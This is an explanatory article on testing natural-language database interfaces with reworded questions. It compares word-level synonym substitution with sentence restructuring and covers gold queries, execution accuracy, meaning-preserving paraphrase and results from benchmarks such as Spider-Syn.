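# Testing natural-language interfaces with paraphrased questions: replacing key words versus restructuring the sentence

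## What a paraphrase test measures

A natural-language interface takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer from structured data, usually a table or a database. It serves people who need facts from the data but do not know how to write a database query. One way to test such a system is to reword questions whose correct answers are known, without changing what they ask, and count how many it no longer answers correctly. This paraphrase test tries to measure brittleness, the tendency to give wrong answers when only the wording of a question changes.

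These interfaces come in two forms. A text-to-SQL system turns the question into a query in SQL, the standard database language, and runs it. A table question answering system returns an answer from a table, with or without writing a query. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *ROBUT*, give two reasons why researchers began to skip the query. Training a text-to-SQL system takes large numbers of questions paired with SQL, which are expensive to produce, and such systems tend to use only the column headers and ignore the cells. The difference matters to a tester mostly when something breaks, because a text-to-SQL query can show that the system filtered on the wrong column, while a system that skips the query gives the tester only the answer to examine.

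### One table and one question

Suppose a database holds a single table called teacher:

| name | age | hometown |
|---|---|---|
| Okafor | 58 | Leeds |
| Marsh | 61 | York |
| Lindqvist | 44 | Leeds |
| Devi | 29 | Leeds |

A user types "Show the names of teachers whose hometown is Leeds, oldest first". The correct SQL is:

```
SELECT name FROM teacher
WHERE hometown = 'Leeds'
ORDER BY age DESC;
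```

It returns Okafor, Lindqvist and Devi, in that order.

The schema of a database consists of the names of its tables and columns and the links between them. Here that means one table name and three column names. Before the system can write the query, it has to match the words of the question to the tables, columns and values they refer to, which researchers call schema linking. Most of this is easy here. "Names" matches name, "teachers" matches teacher, "hometown" matches hometown, and "Leeds" is a value in the hometown column. "Oldest first" is harder because the word "age" is not in the question. A column that is needed to answer a question but is not named in it is called an implied column.

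Linking is much harder in real databases. Deng, Awadallah and colleagues (2020), in *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL*, point out that users refer to a column in many different ways, that the system has to handle schemas it never saw in training, and that it sometimes cannot read the cells. Suhr, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Unexplored Generalization Challenges for Cross-Database Semantic Parsing*, give the example of "what states are next to the mississippi", asked of a database in which Mississippi is both a state and a river. In a sample of their own system's errors on unfamiliar databases, 40% came from comparing a value with the wrong column. One predicted query searched for "James Bond" among directors' names instead of film titles.

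### What counts as a correct answer

A test set pairs each question with a correct query, called the gold query, or a correct answer, called the gold answer. There are two common ways to compare a system's output with these.

Exact match compares the queries themselves. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes a strict form in which the two queries must be identical, so a query that lists the same two conditions in the other order scores zero. A looser version splits each query into its clauses and compares the contents of each clause as a set. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced this version for its own test set and left values out of the comparison, so a query for teachers from York would match the gold query for teachers from Leeds. This version can also reject a correct query that gets the answer in an unusual way.

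Execution accuracy ignores the text of the query and compares results. Write P for the predicted query, G for the gold query, D for the database and f(Q, D) for whatever query Q returns on D. Over N questions,

EX = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ f(Pᵢ, Dᵢ) = f(Gᵢ, Dᵢ) ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the two results agree and 0 if they do not. Suhr and colleagues add a rule about order: if the gold query sorts its rows, the rows must come back in the same order, and otherwise any order will do. The rule matters for "oldest first".

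The weakness of this method is that a wrong query can return the right result by luck. In the table above, the three Leeds teachers are already in order of age, so a query that forgot to sort would probably still return the right list. The problem is large with some databases. On a set of restaurant questions, Suhr and colleagues calculated that a system that always returned an empty table would score 51.6%, because so many of the gold queries return nothing. The usual remedy is test-suite accuracy. The tester runs both queries on several databases with the same schema but different contents, and counts a prediction as correct only if the results agree on all of them. For example, a second copy of the teacher table in which Devi is 70 would expose the missing sort.

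The comparison is simpler for table question answering, where the tester checks whether the predicted answer equals the gold answer. Zhao and colleagues also call this exact match, although no query is involved. The abbreviation "EM" means exact match in most papers but execution match in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth, 2025), so the two numbers are not comparable.

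These measurements assume that the gold query is correct. Dave and colleagues cite audits in which experts found annotation errors in more than half of the examples they examined from two current test sets, BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow.

### Why a high score can hide brittleness

Much text-to-SQL testing, including a lot of the work on paraphrase, starts from the Spider dataset. Eleven computer science students spent about 1,000 hours producing its 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries over 200 databases. In its main setting, no database appears in both the training and test sets, so a system cannot succeed by memorizing queries. In 2018 the best system that Yu and colleagues tried reached 12.4% by exact match. Dave and colleagues report 91.2% for an agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview model. The two scores may well be based on different measures, but the increase is very large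 either way.

The trouble is that several of the team's choices pushed the questions and the schema towards the same vocabulary. The students wrote their questions in a web tool that showed them the columns and contents of every table. Their instructions ruled out vague questions, such as asking for "the most popular class" when the database held enrolment numbers, and required each question to spell out what to return. The team also replaced abbreviated column names such as "stu_id" with ordinary words. These choices were reasonable for testing the writing of complex queries separately from other difficulties.

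When a question contains a column name such as "hometown", a system can match the word to the column and put it in the query without knowing what a hometown is. Some text-to-SQL systems had an explicit string-matching step that passed its results to the main model as hints. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution*, observe that most questions in Spider state the table and column names outright, and that a real user could write such questions only by knowing the schema precisely.

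Two groups have estimated how often a question names every column that the gold query compares with a value. Suhr and colleagues got 72.4% for Spider's development set (the public part that most researchers test on) and between 0% and 32.4% for eight older datasets. Deng and colleagues got 39.2% for the same Spider questions. The Spider figures differ mostly because Deng and colleagues left out questions like "How many teachers are there?", which compare no column with a value and so pass automatically. Suhr and colleagues mention that about 55% of Spider questions need no value copied into the query. If all of those pass, along with 39.2% of the remaining 45%, the total is about 73%, close to the higher figure. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how often questions name the columns needed for filtering. Deng and colleagues then edited 508 of the questions to remove explicit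 column names, and the share fell to 1.8%.

Suhr and colleagues ran one system, trained on Spider and a simpler dataset, on all nine sets of questions. It reached 69.0% execution accuracy on Spider and between 0.5% and 41.6% on the other eight, even after they had filtered out many questions that looked impossible to answer. This suggests that the overlap inflates scores, but the datasets also differ in other ways. Some of the databases are far larger, and some have conventions that nobody could guess, such as returning ID numbers instead of titles when a question asks for papers. A paraphrase test gives clearer evidence because it changes only the wording and keeps the database and the gold query fixed.

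A system can rely on more than schema words. In WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, questions that require counting usually begin with "how many". Zhao and colleagues found that models trained on the set were likely to go wrong when the same question began with "what is the quantity of".

Large language models still seem somewhat sensitive to rewording, even though they have no explicit string-matching step. Safarzadeh and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, with no special training on Spider, and its execution accuracy fell from 77.1% on the original questions to 66.9% on reworded ones. Some of that loss may come from rewordings that changed the question's meaning.

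### Replacing words and restructuring the sentence

The question about Leeds has many possible rewordings, and three of them will do to mark out the territory.

| Kind of rewrite | Wording | Is the original SQL still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Show the names of instructors whose birthplace is Leeds, oldest first | Yes |
| Structural | Of the teachers whose hometown is Leeds, show the names, oldest first | Yes |
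| Different question | Who is the oldest teacher from Leeds? | No |

The word-level rewrite replaces two words that name parts of the schema with synonyms and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. String matching then fails, because neither "instructors" nor "birthplace" occurs in the database. The structural rewrite keeps every key word but changes the order of the sentence. A system that matches strings will still find teacher, hometown and name, but it has to work out again which column to filter on and which to return.

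The correct answer to the last rewording in the table is one person, but the gold query returns three, a difference that is easy to miss. An interface that replies "Okafor" has answered correctly, but a tester who scores it against the original gold answer will mark it wrong. A rewrite belongs in the test only if it is meaning-preserving, that is, if the original gold query is still correct for it.

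The published definitions of the two kinds of paraphrase come most directly from RobuT, a table question answering benchmark by Zhao and colleagues. For word-level changes, they told annotators to focus on the question's key entities, for instance by replacing one with a synonym. For sentence-level changes, they told annotators to restructure the sentence but keep its overall meaning. They did not allow annotators to add noise to a question, reasoning that this would change its meaning. The systems they tested lost accuracy on both kinds of paraphrase.

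The sentence-level definition does not require a paraphrase to keep the key words. *DR.SPIDER* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) paraphrases "teachers whose hometown are" at both levels. The word-level version replaces "hometown" with "birthplace", while the sentence-level version is "teachers who were born in". The sentence-level version changes the grammar and also drops the noun that pointed to the column, so if an interface fails on it, the tester cannot tell which change caused the failure.

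The same mixture runs through their whole benchmark. Chang and colleagues sort reworded questions into nine categories and regard them all as sentence-level paraphrase. Eight of the nine also alter or remove the words that point to a column, a value or an SQL operation such as sorting. The ninth holds general changes of syntax, which they treat as a control group. A published figure for "sentence-level" rewrites therefore often covers both kinds of change. Comparing replaced words with restructured sentences requires structural rewrites that leave the key words alone, like the one in the table above.

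### The steps of a test

A tester who wants that comparison goes through six steps.

1. **Define sameness.** Settle what makes two questions the same before writing any rewrites. The working rule is that the original gold query must still be correct, and it needs some care at the edges. "Birthplace" can stand for "hometown" in the teacher table only because the table has no separate column for place of birth.

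2. **Write the rewrites.** Produce word-level and structural rewrites separately, and from the same original questions where possible. Otherwise a difference between the two scores may only reflect harder questions in one of the piles.

3. **Check them.** Rewrites go wrong easily, even in published work. One Spider question asks how many countries each continent has and requests the continent's ID, its name and the count. Safarzadeh and colleagues present "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?" as an equivalent. The new wording never mentions the ID, so a system that sensibly leaves it out gets no credit.

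4. **Score.** The plainest measure is the accuracy drop: accuracy on the original questions minus accuracy on their rewrites, in percentage points. Robustness accuracy looks only at the questions that the system answered correctly before rewriting and gives the share that it still answers correctly afterwards.

5. **Compare.** Set the loss on word-level rewrites beside the loss on structural ones. An interface that fails on "instructors" and "birthplace" but copes with the reordered sentence probably has a linking problem. If it fails the other way round, the fault more likely lies in how it reads the grammar.

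6. **Repair.** The remedy depends on the comparison. A list of alternative names for each column may be enough to rescue "birthplace", and it would do nothing for an interface that loses its way when the sentence begins with "Of the teachers".

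## Deciding when two questions ask for the same thing

A rewritten question belongs in a paraphrase test only if the original gold query is still correct for it. "Correct" needs a definition, because it could mean correct to an ordinary reader, correct for this schema, or correct only on the rows currently in the database.

### The ideal parser

Huang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers*, stated the rule formally. They tested semantic parsers, programs that turn a sentence into a logical form, meaning a query or similar expression that a computer can execute. A text-to-SQL system is a semantic parser whose logical forms are SQL queries. Write x for the original question, y for its gold logical form and B(x) for all the rewordings that the tester permits. Let o be an ideal parser, which always gives the correct logical form. The rewrites that belong in the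 test are

S(x, y) = { (x̂, y) : x̂ ∈ B(x) and o(x̂) = y }

A system f fails on a rewritten question x̂ if f(x̂) ≠ y, where y is the correct output for the original question. The failure counts against the system only if an ideal parser would give the rewrite the same logical form as the original. For the original "what state is the largest in population", both "state with the largest population" and the clumsy "the largest population is in what state" meet this condition.

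No ideal parser exists, so Huang and colleagues used human judges instead and required the two questions to have exactly the same meaning. The equals sign also has to allow for differently written queries, since one request can have several correct ones. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020), which introduced test-suite accuracy, calls two queries equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database. By that definition, "teachers over 34" and "teachers aged at least 35" ask for the same thing when ages are whole numbers, although the SQL differs.

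Huang and colleagues exclude everything else because a system that produces the right logical form for a question whose meaning has changed has made no error. Scoring it against the original gold query would still count it as wrong, as happened with the interface that answered "Okafor" when asked for the oldest teacher from Leeds.

Rewrites that change what a question asks for skew scores in favor of careless systems. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 rewrites ask for something new but are still marked against the original answers. A system that answers every rewrite correctly scores 90% and seems to have lost ten points to brittleness, while a system that overlooks the change and returns the old answer gets full marks on those 100. Such rewrites also make it unclear whether a drop in scores comes from brittleness or poor paraphrases. *SPENCE* (2026), a study that rewrites the syntax of benchmark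 questions, used a human check of equivalence to rule out poor paraphrases as the cause of its falling scores.

### Where the criterion came from

The idea comes from machine translation. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) studied attacks that alter a sentence slightly to make a translation program fail. They criticized most earlier work on such attacks for not checking whether the altered sentence kept its meaning. Without that check, changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" would count as a valid attack, even though a good translation should change too. One unrestricted attack they tested replaced the first word of the French for "Why do this?" with a word meaning "building".

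They proposed that an attack should preserve the meaning of the input and destroy the meaning of the output. To measure this they added two numbers, each between 0 and 1:

success = s + d

In the sum s + d, s is the similarity between the original and altered inputs, and d is the fraction of its translation quality that the program loses. A sum above 1 means the attack did more damage to the output than to the input. Human judges rate similarity on a scale from 0 to 5, where 2 means some key information is different and 3 means only the details differ.

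This trade-off does not carry over well to databases. A translation can be partly right, but a query result is usually scored as right or wrong, so d equals 1 whenever a system gets a question wrong that it used to get right. Any rewrite with a similarity above zero then passes. For example, a rewrite that judges rate 2 out of 5 would score 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, even though it changed key information. Michel and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and advised a different success threshold for tasks with all-or-nothing scoring. Huang and colleagues in effect set the threshold at its maximum by requiring exactly the same meaning. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis that includes the translation work, describes Huang and colleagues' work as an adaptation of the same framework.

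### Three standards of sameness

Whether two questions have "exactly the same meaning" can be judged by different standards. The examples below apply three standards to some changes of wording, mostly involving the teacher table.

| Change of wording | Same meaning to a reader? | Same query, given the schema? | Same result on the current data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" to "puppy", where the database records only dogs and cats | No | Arguably | Yes, if the query is the same |
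| "hometown" to "birthplace", with only a hometown column | Roughly | Yes | Yes |
| "hometown" to "birthplace", with a separate birthplace column | Roughly | No | Depends on the rows |
| "teachers from York" to "teachers over 60" | No | No | Yes, both return Marsh |

The puppy case comes from Spider-Syn, a set of synonym rewrites by Gan and colleagues. They changed "How many dog pets are raised by female students?" to ask about "puppy pets" but kept the condition `pettype = 'dog'`, because the column has a value for dogs and none for puppies. They acknowledge that their substitutions guarantee consistent SQL but not exactly the same meaning.

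That is a reasonable standard for an interface, since users do not know which words the database contains. The puppy case is less clear. Another Spider question about pets, which Chang and colleagues reproduce, sorts on a column called pet_age. If that column is in the same table as the one the gold query uses, a system could look for young dogs, which would match the question more closely than the gold query does. Such cases are rare in Spider-Syn, where only 27 of the 5,672 modified questions have a changed value word. A tester would still do well to avoid replacements with a narrower meaning than the original word.

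Judging by the schema also rules out some replacements that a reader would accept. Gan and colleagues did not treat "nationality" and "country" as interchangeable in a database where "country" meant the country of birth. But they allowed "flight code" for "flight number", although "code" and "number" are not synonyms in general. They also note that users would naturally say "city" for a location column that stores only city names. A synonym approved for one database therefore needs to be checked again before it is used on another.

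More recent work follows the same standard. Dave and colleagues warn that paraphrasing a question without considering the schema can change which columns its words refer to. Safarzadeh and colleagues try to prevent this by generating new questions from the gold query and the schema, but their paraphrase about the "distribution of countries" still left out an output column.

A program can compare two queries by running both on the current data. Different results prove that the queries differ, but queries with different meanings can also return the same results. Zhong and colleagues made an average of 94 near misses for each gold query in Spider's development set, each with one small change such as a different column or number. On a single database, 5% of them returned the same result as the gold query.

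*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) used a solver to search for small databases on which a system's query and the gold query would give different results. When the researchers ran it on ten systems and BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL test set, measured accuracy fell by 11.3% to 14.2%. Often the gold query was wrong. In one case it should have excluded two normal values of a blood test, but its condition was written so that SQL ignored the second value. The system's query and the gold query still happened to return the same date of birth. If the gold query was wrong for the original question, it will also be wrong for any paraphrase, so the question should be removed from the test.

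The middle standard is the right one here, with one addition. A rewrite preserves meaning if a careful person who knows the schema and the kind of data it holds would answer it with a query equivalent to the original gold query, and could not defend a query that isn't equivalent.

### How rewrites change the request

Most bad rewrites go wrong in one of a few ways, each easy to see in the SQL. The last row of this table assumes that a birthplace column has been added to the teacher table.

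| What goes wrong | Original and rewrite | Original SQL | SQL for the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| An output column disappears | "Show teachers' names and ages" / "Who are the teachers?" | `SELECT name, age FROM teacher` | `SELECT name FROM teacher` |
| A list becomes a count | "List the teachers from Leeds" / "Give the number of teachers from Leeds" | `SELECT name ... WHERE hometown = 'Leeds'` | `SELECT COUNT(*) ... WHERE hometown = 'Leeds'` |
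| The sort order disappears | "Show teachers' names, oldest first" / "Show teachers' names" | `SELECT name ... ORDER BY age DESC` | `SELECT name FROM teacher` |
| The limit disappears | "Name the oldest teacher" / "Name the teachers from oldest to youngest" | `... ORDER BY age DESC LIMIT 1` | `... ORDER BY age DESC` |
| A boundary moves | "teachers older than 58" / "teachers aged at least 58" | `... WHERE age > 58` | `... WHERE age >= 58` |
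| A synonym fits two columns | "hometown is Leeds" / "place of origin is Leeds" | `... WHERE hometown = 'Leeds'` | `hometown = 'Leeds'` or `birthplace = 'Leeds'` |

A paraphrase can easily leave out an output column. As an example of what to avoid, Chang and colleagues showed their paraphrasers a request for an airline's abbreviation and country that had been reworded as a request for its "details". Their reviewers also rejected "Which songs have titles and singers?" as a version of a question asking for song titles and singer names. The words are nearly the same, but the new question turns the two columns to return into a condition to satisfy. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) found in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* that current systems can also drop an output column, or change a formula, when they rewrite a request to include a user's clarification.

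A clear case of a list turning into a count appears in Chang and colleagues' own table of paraphrase types. It pairs "Find all airlines that have at least 10 flights" with "Show the number of airlines that have at least ten flights". In simplified SQL, the two requests are:

```
SELECT airline FROM flights
GROUP BY airline HAVING COUNT(*) >= 10;

SELECT COUNT(*) FROM (
  SELECT airline FROM flights
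  GROUP BY airline HAVING COUNT(*) >= 10);
```

The table presents the pair as an example of rewording a value, and the change from "10" to "ten" is harmless. The other change replaces a list of airlines with a single figure. The pair is an illustration and may not be in the finished benchmark, but experts had already screened the batch it comes from for changes of meaning.

Boundary values cause trouble because including or excluding them often doesn't change the results. Okafor is 58, so "older than 58" returns only Marsh, while "at least 58" returns both of them. If nobody in the table were exactly 58, both questions would return the same results. Even people who work with these phrases daily can mix them up. The appendix by Chang and colleagues lists "at most" for `>=` and "at least" for `<=`, reversing them. This is probably a printing error, since their worked example has them right,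 but a program that followed the printed list would produce wrong gold queries.

The two kinds of rewrite probably do not carry these risks equally. Replacing a word leaves most of the sentence unchanged, so the main danger is a synonym that refers to a different column or to two columns at once. Restructuring a sentence means rewriting much of it, so any part of the request can be lost. A tester who keeps the faulty rewrites may therefore conclude that a system handles sentence structure poorly when in fact more of the structural rewrites were faulty.

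### Changing the meaning on purpose

A test made up only of meaning-preserving rewrites can't show whether a system notices when the meaning changes. For example, a system might answer every question about a tournament's youngest winners with the query for the three youngest. It would pass every rewording of "Who are the 3 youngest winners?" but give the wrong answer when asked for the five youngest.

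Chang and colleagues built a separate test on this principle. They altered one part of the gold query, made the matching small change in the question, and scored the system against the new query. They used only phrases that are common in Spider's training questions, so that unfamiliar wording would not cause any drop in accuracy. They measured execution accuracy before and after the change for RATSQL, an older text-to-SQL system, and PICARD, the most accurate system on Spider that they tested.

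| What changes | Example | RATSQL | PICARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "more than one" to "at least one" | 62.9 to 59.6 | 68.0 to 68.0 |
| Sort order | oldest first to youngest first | 72.9 to 68.2 | 79.2 to 74.5 |
| A number that is not a stored value | "3 youngest winners" to "5 youngest winners" | 77.9 to 58.8 | 83.2 to 77.1 |
| A stored text value | France to Netherlands | 57.5 to 51.2 | 64.7 to 65.1 |
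| A stored number | horsepower over 150 to over 145 | 72.9 to 74.4 | 86.3 to 85.1 |
| Average | | 68.8 to 62.4 | 76.3 to 74.0 |

PICARD lost 2.3 points on average here, against 11.0 on the benchmark's paraphrases. It mostly handled changes to words that mattered, and had more trouble when the wording changed but the meaning stayed the same. The exception is the number row, where PICARD handled "3 youngest winners" correctly but took "8 youngest winners" to mean winners whose age is 8, so its first answer did not come from a general rule that a number in that position sets the limit. That set has only 131 questions, and PICARD's loss amounts to about eight of them. Codex, a large language model that Chang and colleagues ran without training it on Spider, rose from 87.8% to 89.3% on the same questions.

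The results of such a test should stay separate from the accuracy drop on paraphrases, because averaging them would hide two different kinds of failure. A system fails this test when it ignores or misreads a change in what the question asks for. It fails on a paraphrase when it reacts to new wording even though the question still asks for the same thing.

### Rewrites with more than one right answer

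Some rewrites neither keep the question's original meaning nor clearly give it a new one. The formal definition can cover them if the ideal parser returns a set of queries. Let O(x̂, D) be the set of queries that a careful reader could defend as a reading of the rewrite x̂ on database D, counting equivalent queries as one.

- If O contains only y, the rewrite is meaning-preserving.
- If O does not contain y, the meaning has changed.
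- If O contains y and at least one other query, the rewrite is ambiguous.

Ambiguity depends on the schema as much as on the question. A question about an arena's capacity becomes ambiguous when the table has separate columns for seating and standing. Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* by keeping Spider's questions and changing the databases, for instance by replacing one column with two whose names were both synonyms of the original. This produced more than 3,000 questions with two valid queries each. They point out that robustness benchmarks, including the one by Chang and colleagues, still assign a single query to each question.

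Word-level rewrites mostly risk this sort of column ambiguity. Restructuring can cause other kinds, which *AMBROSIA* (2024) collects in a benchmark of ambiguous questions. One is attachment ambiguity, where a phrase could modify one noun or several. In "List all banquet halls and conference rooms with a 200 person capacity", the capacity may or may not apply to the banquet halls. Another is scope ambiguity, where the treatments available "for each spa" could mean every spa's own list or only the treatments that all the spas share.

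The teacher table shows how easily reordering does this. "Show all the teachers from York and the over-50s from Leeds" is clear. "Show all the teachers from York and Leeds who are over 50" has two readings:

```
WHERE hometown = 'York'
   OR (hometown = 'Leeds' AND age > 50);

WHERE hometown IN ('York', 'Leeds') AND age > 50;
```

Both return Okafor and Marsh, so nobody comparing results on the current data would notice.

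Vagueness is harder to avoid because some questions start out vague. *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) gives the example "Where are the clinics located?", which could fairly be answered with the neighbourhood, the city or both. The calculation a question calls for can be just as unclear. One BIRD question asks how many accounts made a certain kind of transaction. Xu and colleagues report that the gold query counts joined rows and returns 2,260, while counting each account once gives 55. They found 156 questions in BIRD's development set, one in ten, whose answer changes under another reading of this sort. On 79 where they judged both readings valid, accepting either one raised the accuracy of four recent language models from 25% to 57%.

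If the original question is ambiguous, a harmless rewording can switch a system from one valid reading to the other, and the test will count the new answer as wrong. The tester should therefore check both originals and rewrites for ambiguity and exclude the ambiguous ones from the main count, though they can still be useful in a separate test. Xu and colleagues asked the same four models 204 open questions. In cases where a model could compute both readings when asked for each separately, the models gave both answers only 15% to 58% of the time. A user who gets 2,260 from one wording and 55 from another has a problem even though each answer is defensible, so the system should report which reading it chose.

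## Writing word-level rewrites

To write a word-level rewrite, the tester marks the words that refer to the database, chooses which to replace, finds candidate synonyms, throws out any that fit another table or column, and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. The tester can apply these five steps to the question "Show the names of teachers whose hometown is Leeds, oldest first."

The gold query is a good guide for the marking because each table, column and value in it should correspond to something in the question.

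| Word | What it refers to | Replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| names | the name column | No, there is no more ordinary word for it |
| teachers | the teacher table | Yes |
| hometown | the hometown column | Yes |
| Leeds | a value in the hometown column | No, the city has no everyday synonym |
| oldest | the sort order and the implied column age | No, it does not name a column |

It is best to replace the two remaining words in separate rewrites, one with "instructors" and one with "birthplace", so that a failure can be traced to a single word. A third rewrite with both replacements shows whether an interface that handles each change alone can handle both together.

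Replacements for "teachers" might include "instructors", "educators" and "staff". The tester compares each one with the whole schema, including tables that the gold query doesn't use, because the interface has to choose among those too. The tester would reject "staff" if the database had another table for office workers.

After that, the only changes allowed are those that grammar requires, such as "a" becoming "an". This is easy to get wrong. In Spider-Syn, the set of synonym rewrites by Gan and colleagues, "Which courses are taught on days MTW?" became "Which curriculum are taught on days MTW?" The verb no longer agrees with its subject, and a curriculum is not quite a course, so if an interface fails on that question, the synonym may not be the only reason.

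### Where to find synonyms

A synonym fits a particular sense of a word, and many words have several senses. Gan and colleagues give the example of "head", which "leader" can replace when it means the person who runs a department but not when it means the body part. The word that shows which sense is meant may be several words away, as "department" is in "Give me the info of heads whose name is Mike in each department".

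A thesaurus offers more synonyms than most people would think of, but someone still has to read the question and pick one with the right sense. Zhao and colleagues gave their annotators a thesaurus website to use when renaming table columns. In a table about sports, for example, "runner-up" could become "second place".

Automatic methods differ in how much context they use. The simplest uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers calculated from the words that appear near each word in a large body of text. It replaces a word with one that has a similar vector. GloVe, a widely used collection of these vectors, has only one vector per word, so different senses of "head" share it. Words with opposite meanings can also have similar vectors because they appear in similar sentences.

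A masked language model such as BERT is trained to fill in hidden words in a sentence, so its suggestions depend on the whole question. BERT-Attack uses such a model to find replacements that make a particular system fail. But when Gan and colleagues gave BERT-Attack only the question, it treated "head" as a body part. They solved this by adding several other questions from the same subject area. They used questions instead of a list of column names because a schema can contain hundreds of irrelevant names, and because full sentences are closer to BERT's training text.

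Their paper shows how each method changed the same two Spider questions. The second asks for "the name and phone for customers with a mailshot with outcome code 'No Response'".

| Source of synonyms | Question about courses and days | Question about a mailshot |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | courses → curriculum | phone → telephone, customers → clients |
| Nearest GloVe vectors | courses → trajectory, days → jour | phone → telephones |
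| BERT-Attack | courses → classes, days → times | phone → telephone, mailshot → mailbox, outcome → result |

"Trajectory" fits a different sense of "course", and "jour" is French. BERT-Attack did better with "classes", but "mailbox" changes the question because a mailshot is a batch of advertising sent by post.

Bad synonyms can make a system look more brittle than it is. RAT-SQL combined with BERT scored 69.7% by exact match on the original questions, 38.0% on the GloVe rewrites, 48.8% on the BERT-Attack rewrites and 48.2% on the human rewrites. Some of the GloVe rewrites no longer made sense, so that score is less informative than the human one. The human annotators were not trying to fool any system, yet their rewrites lowered the score about as much as those from BERT-Attack, a program built to do so.

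Whether the rewriter can see the system's answers also matters. Zhao and colleagues ran a small table question answering model while their annotators worked, and required rewrites that could change its predictions. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it produces harder questions than ordinary users would ask. A tester who wants to estimate the loss in normal use should choose the synonyms before running the system.

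Language models can now do much of the writing. Zhao and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with five to eight worked examples of each kind of paraphrase. Two evaluators then rated 100 of its word-level rewrites and 100 written by human annotators on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was at least 4 for 90% of the GPT-3 rewrites and 96% of the human ones. A hundred rewrites cost about $1.50 from GPT-3 and $80 from people.

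GPT-3's mistakes were fluent enough that a quick reader could miss them. It changed "the 1900's" to "the nineteenth century". When asked to reword "how many" in a question about players, it left the phrase alone and changed "players" to "athletes". Current models are much better and should make fewer such mistakes, but they can still choose a word that fits the wrong column. It is probably best to give a current model the full schema, ask it for several replacements for each word, and have someone who knows the database choose among them.

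### How Spider-Syn was made

Gan and colleagues started from Spider's 7,000 training questions and 1,034 development questions. They wanted to imitate users who don't know the schema, so they mostly chose common words and did not look for replacements that would defeat a particular system. They left four words unchanged, "id", "age", "name" and "year", which they considered the standard terms. A replacement could be a phrase, such as "number of residents" for "population".

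Four graduate students in computer science did the rewriting, one subject area at a time. Each could begin only after the whole team had approved some trial samples. The annotators then checked each other's work and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus, and native English speakers did a second round of review. The team did not rely on the usual statistics for agreement between annotators, since two people can choose different synonyms and both be right.

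To save time, the annotators reviewed a list of replacements without the questions. In the list for a database about the world, "country" became "nation" 35 times and "State" 11 times, while "head" became "leader" twice. Odd synonyms are easy to spot in such a list, but it doesn't show the rewritten sentences, which may be why the annotators missed the ungrammatical "Which curriculum are taught".

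The finished set has 8,034 questions, of which 5,672 are modified. The annotators used 273 words and 189 phrases to replace about 492 different original terms. The reported average is 0.997 changes per question. If that average includes the unmodified questions, as it seems to, the modified ones have about 1.4 changes each, so a failure cannot always be traced to one word.

The training and development questions in Spider-Syn also share 52 modified words or phrases, which make up 35% of the modifications in the development questions. A system trained on Spider-Syn has therefore already seen many of the replacements, so its score is a weaker measure of how it handles unfamiliar ones.

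### What the synonyms broke

Gan and colleagues tested four systems trained only on the original Spider questions. All scores are exact match on the development questions. The last column estimates the drop in score on the questions that the annotators changed.

| System | Spider | Spider-Syn | Drop in points | Drop on changed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 48.5% | 23.6% | 24.9 | 29.5 |
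| IRNet | 53.2% | 28.4% | 24.8 | 29.4 |
| RAT-SQL | 62.7% | 33.6% | 29.1 | 34.5 |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 69.7% | 48.2% | 21.5 | 25.5 |

The correction is needed because 161 of the 1,034 development questions are the same in both sets. A system that gives the same output for the same input cannot lose anything on those, so the whole loss comes from the other 873:

21.5 × 1,034 / 873 ≈ 25.5 points

RAT-SQL lost less with BERT than without it, perhaps because BERT had learned from ordinary text that words like "nation" and "country" are related.

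These systems are now mainly of historical interest, but their scores for separate parts of the query still show what kind of mistake synonyms cause. The scores below are for RAT-SQL with BERT. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the system's output that was correct with the share of the gold query that it found.

| Part of the query | F1 on Spider | F1 on Spider-Syn |
|---|---|---|
| SELECT (what to return) | 0.910 | 0.699 |
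| GROUP BY | 0.816 | 0.553 |
| WHERE (conditions) | 0.772 | 0.715 |
| ORDER BY | 0.831 | 0.768 |
| AND/OR | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| SQL keywords | 0.897 | 0.876 |

The system still recognized when a question called for sorting, grouping or a condition, since its choice of query keywords hardly changed. Its errors were in choosing which column to return or group by, which is consistent with a failure of schema linking. If an interface fails on "instructors" and "birthplace" in this way, its query will have the right structure but use the wrong table or column names.

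Accuracy on the WHERE clause fell less than might be expected, possibly because the question often still contains a stored value. In "teachers whose birthplace is Leeds", the word "Leeds" still identifies the hometown column if the system can search the cells.

Other evidence points to linking. All four systems used explicit string matching, and Gan and colleagues note that removing it greatly reduces accuracy. When they gave RAT-SQL with BERT the annotators' synonyms as alternative names for tables and columns, its score on Spider-Syn rose from 48.2% to 62.6% without further training.

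### Columns, stored values and operations

Zhao and colleagues divide the words that a word-level change can target into three groups: words for columns, cell values and operations. "Who" may refer to an athlete column, "US" to a cell containing "USA", and "how many" to counting. A tester should report results for each group separately, because a system can fail on them for different reasons.

Replacing a column name with a synonym tests whether the interface can match the synonym to the name in the schema. When a synonym replaces a stored value, the result also depends on whether the interface has access to the data. An interface that has only the column names cannot determine whether the table contains "US", "USA" or "United States", so a failure may reflect its lack of access to the cells more than its ability to understand language.

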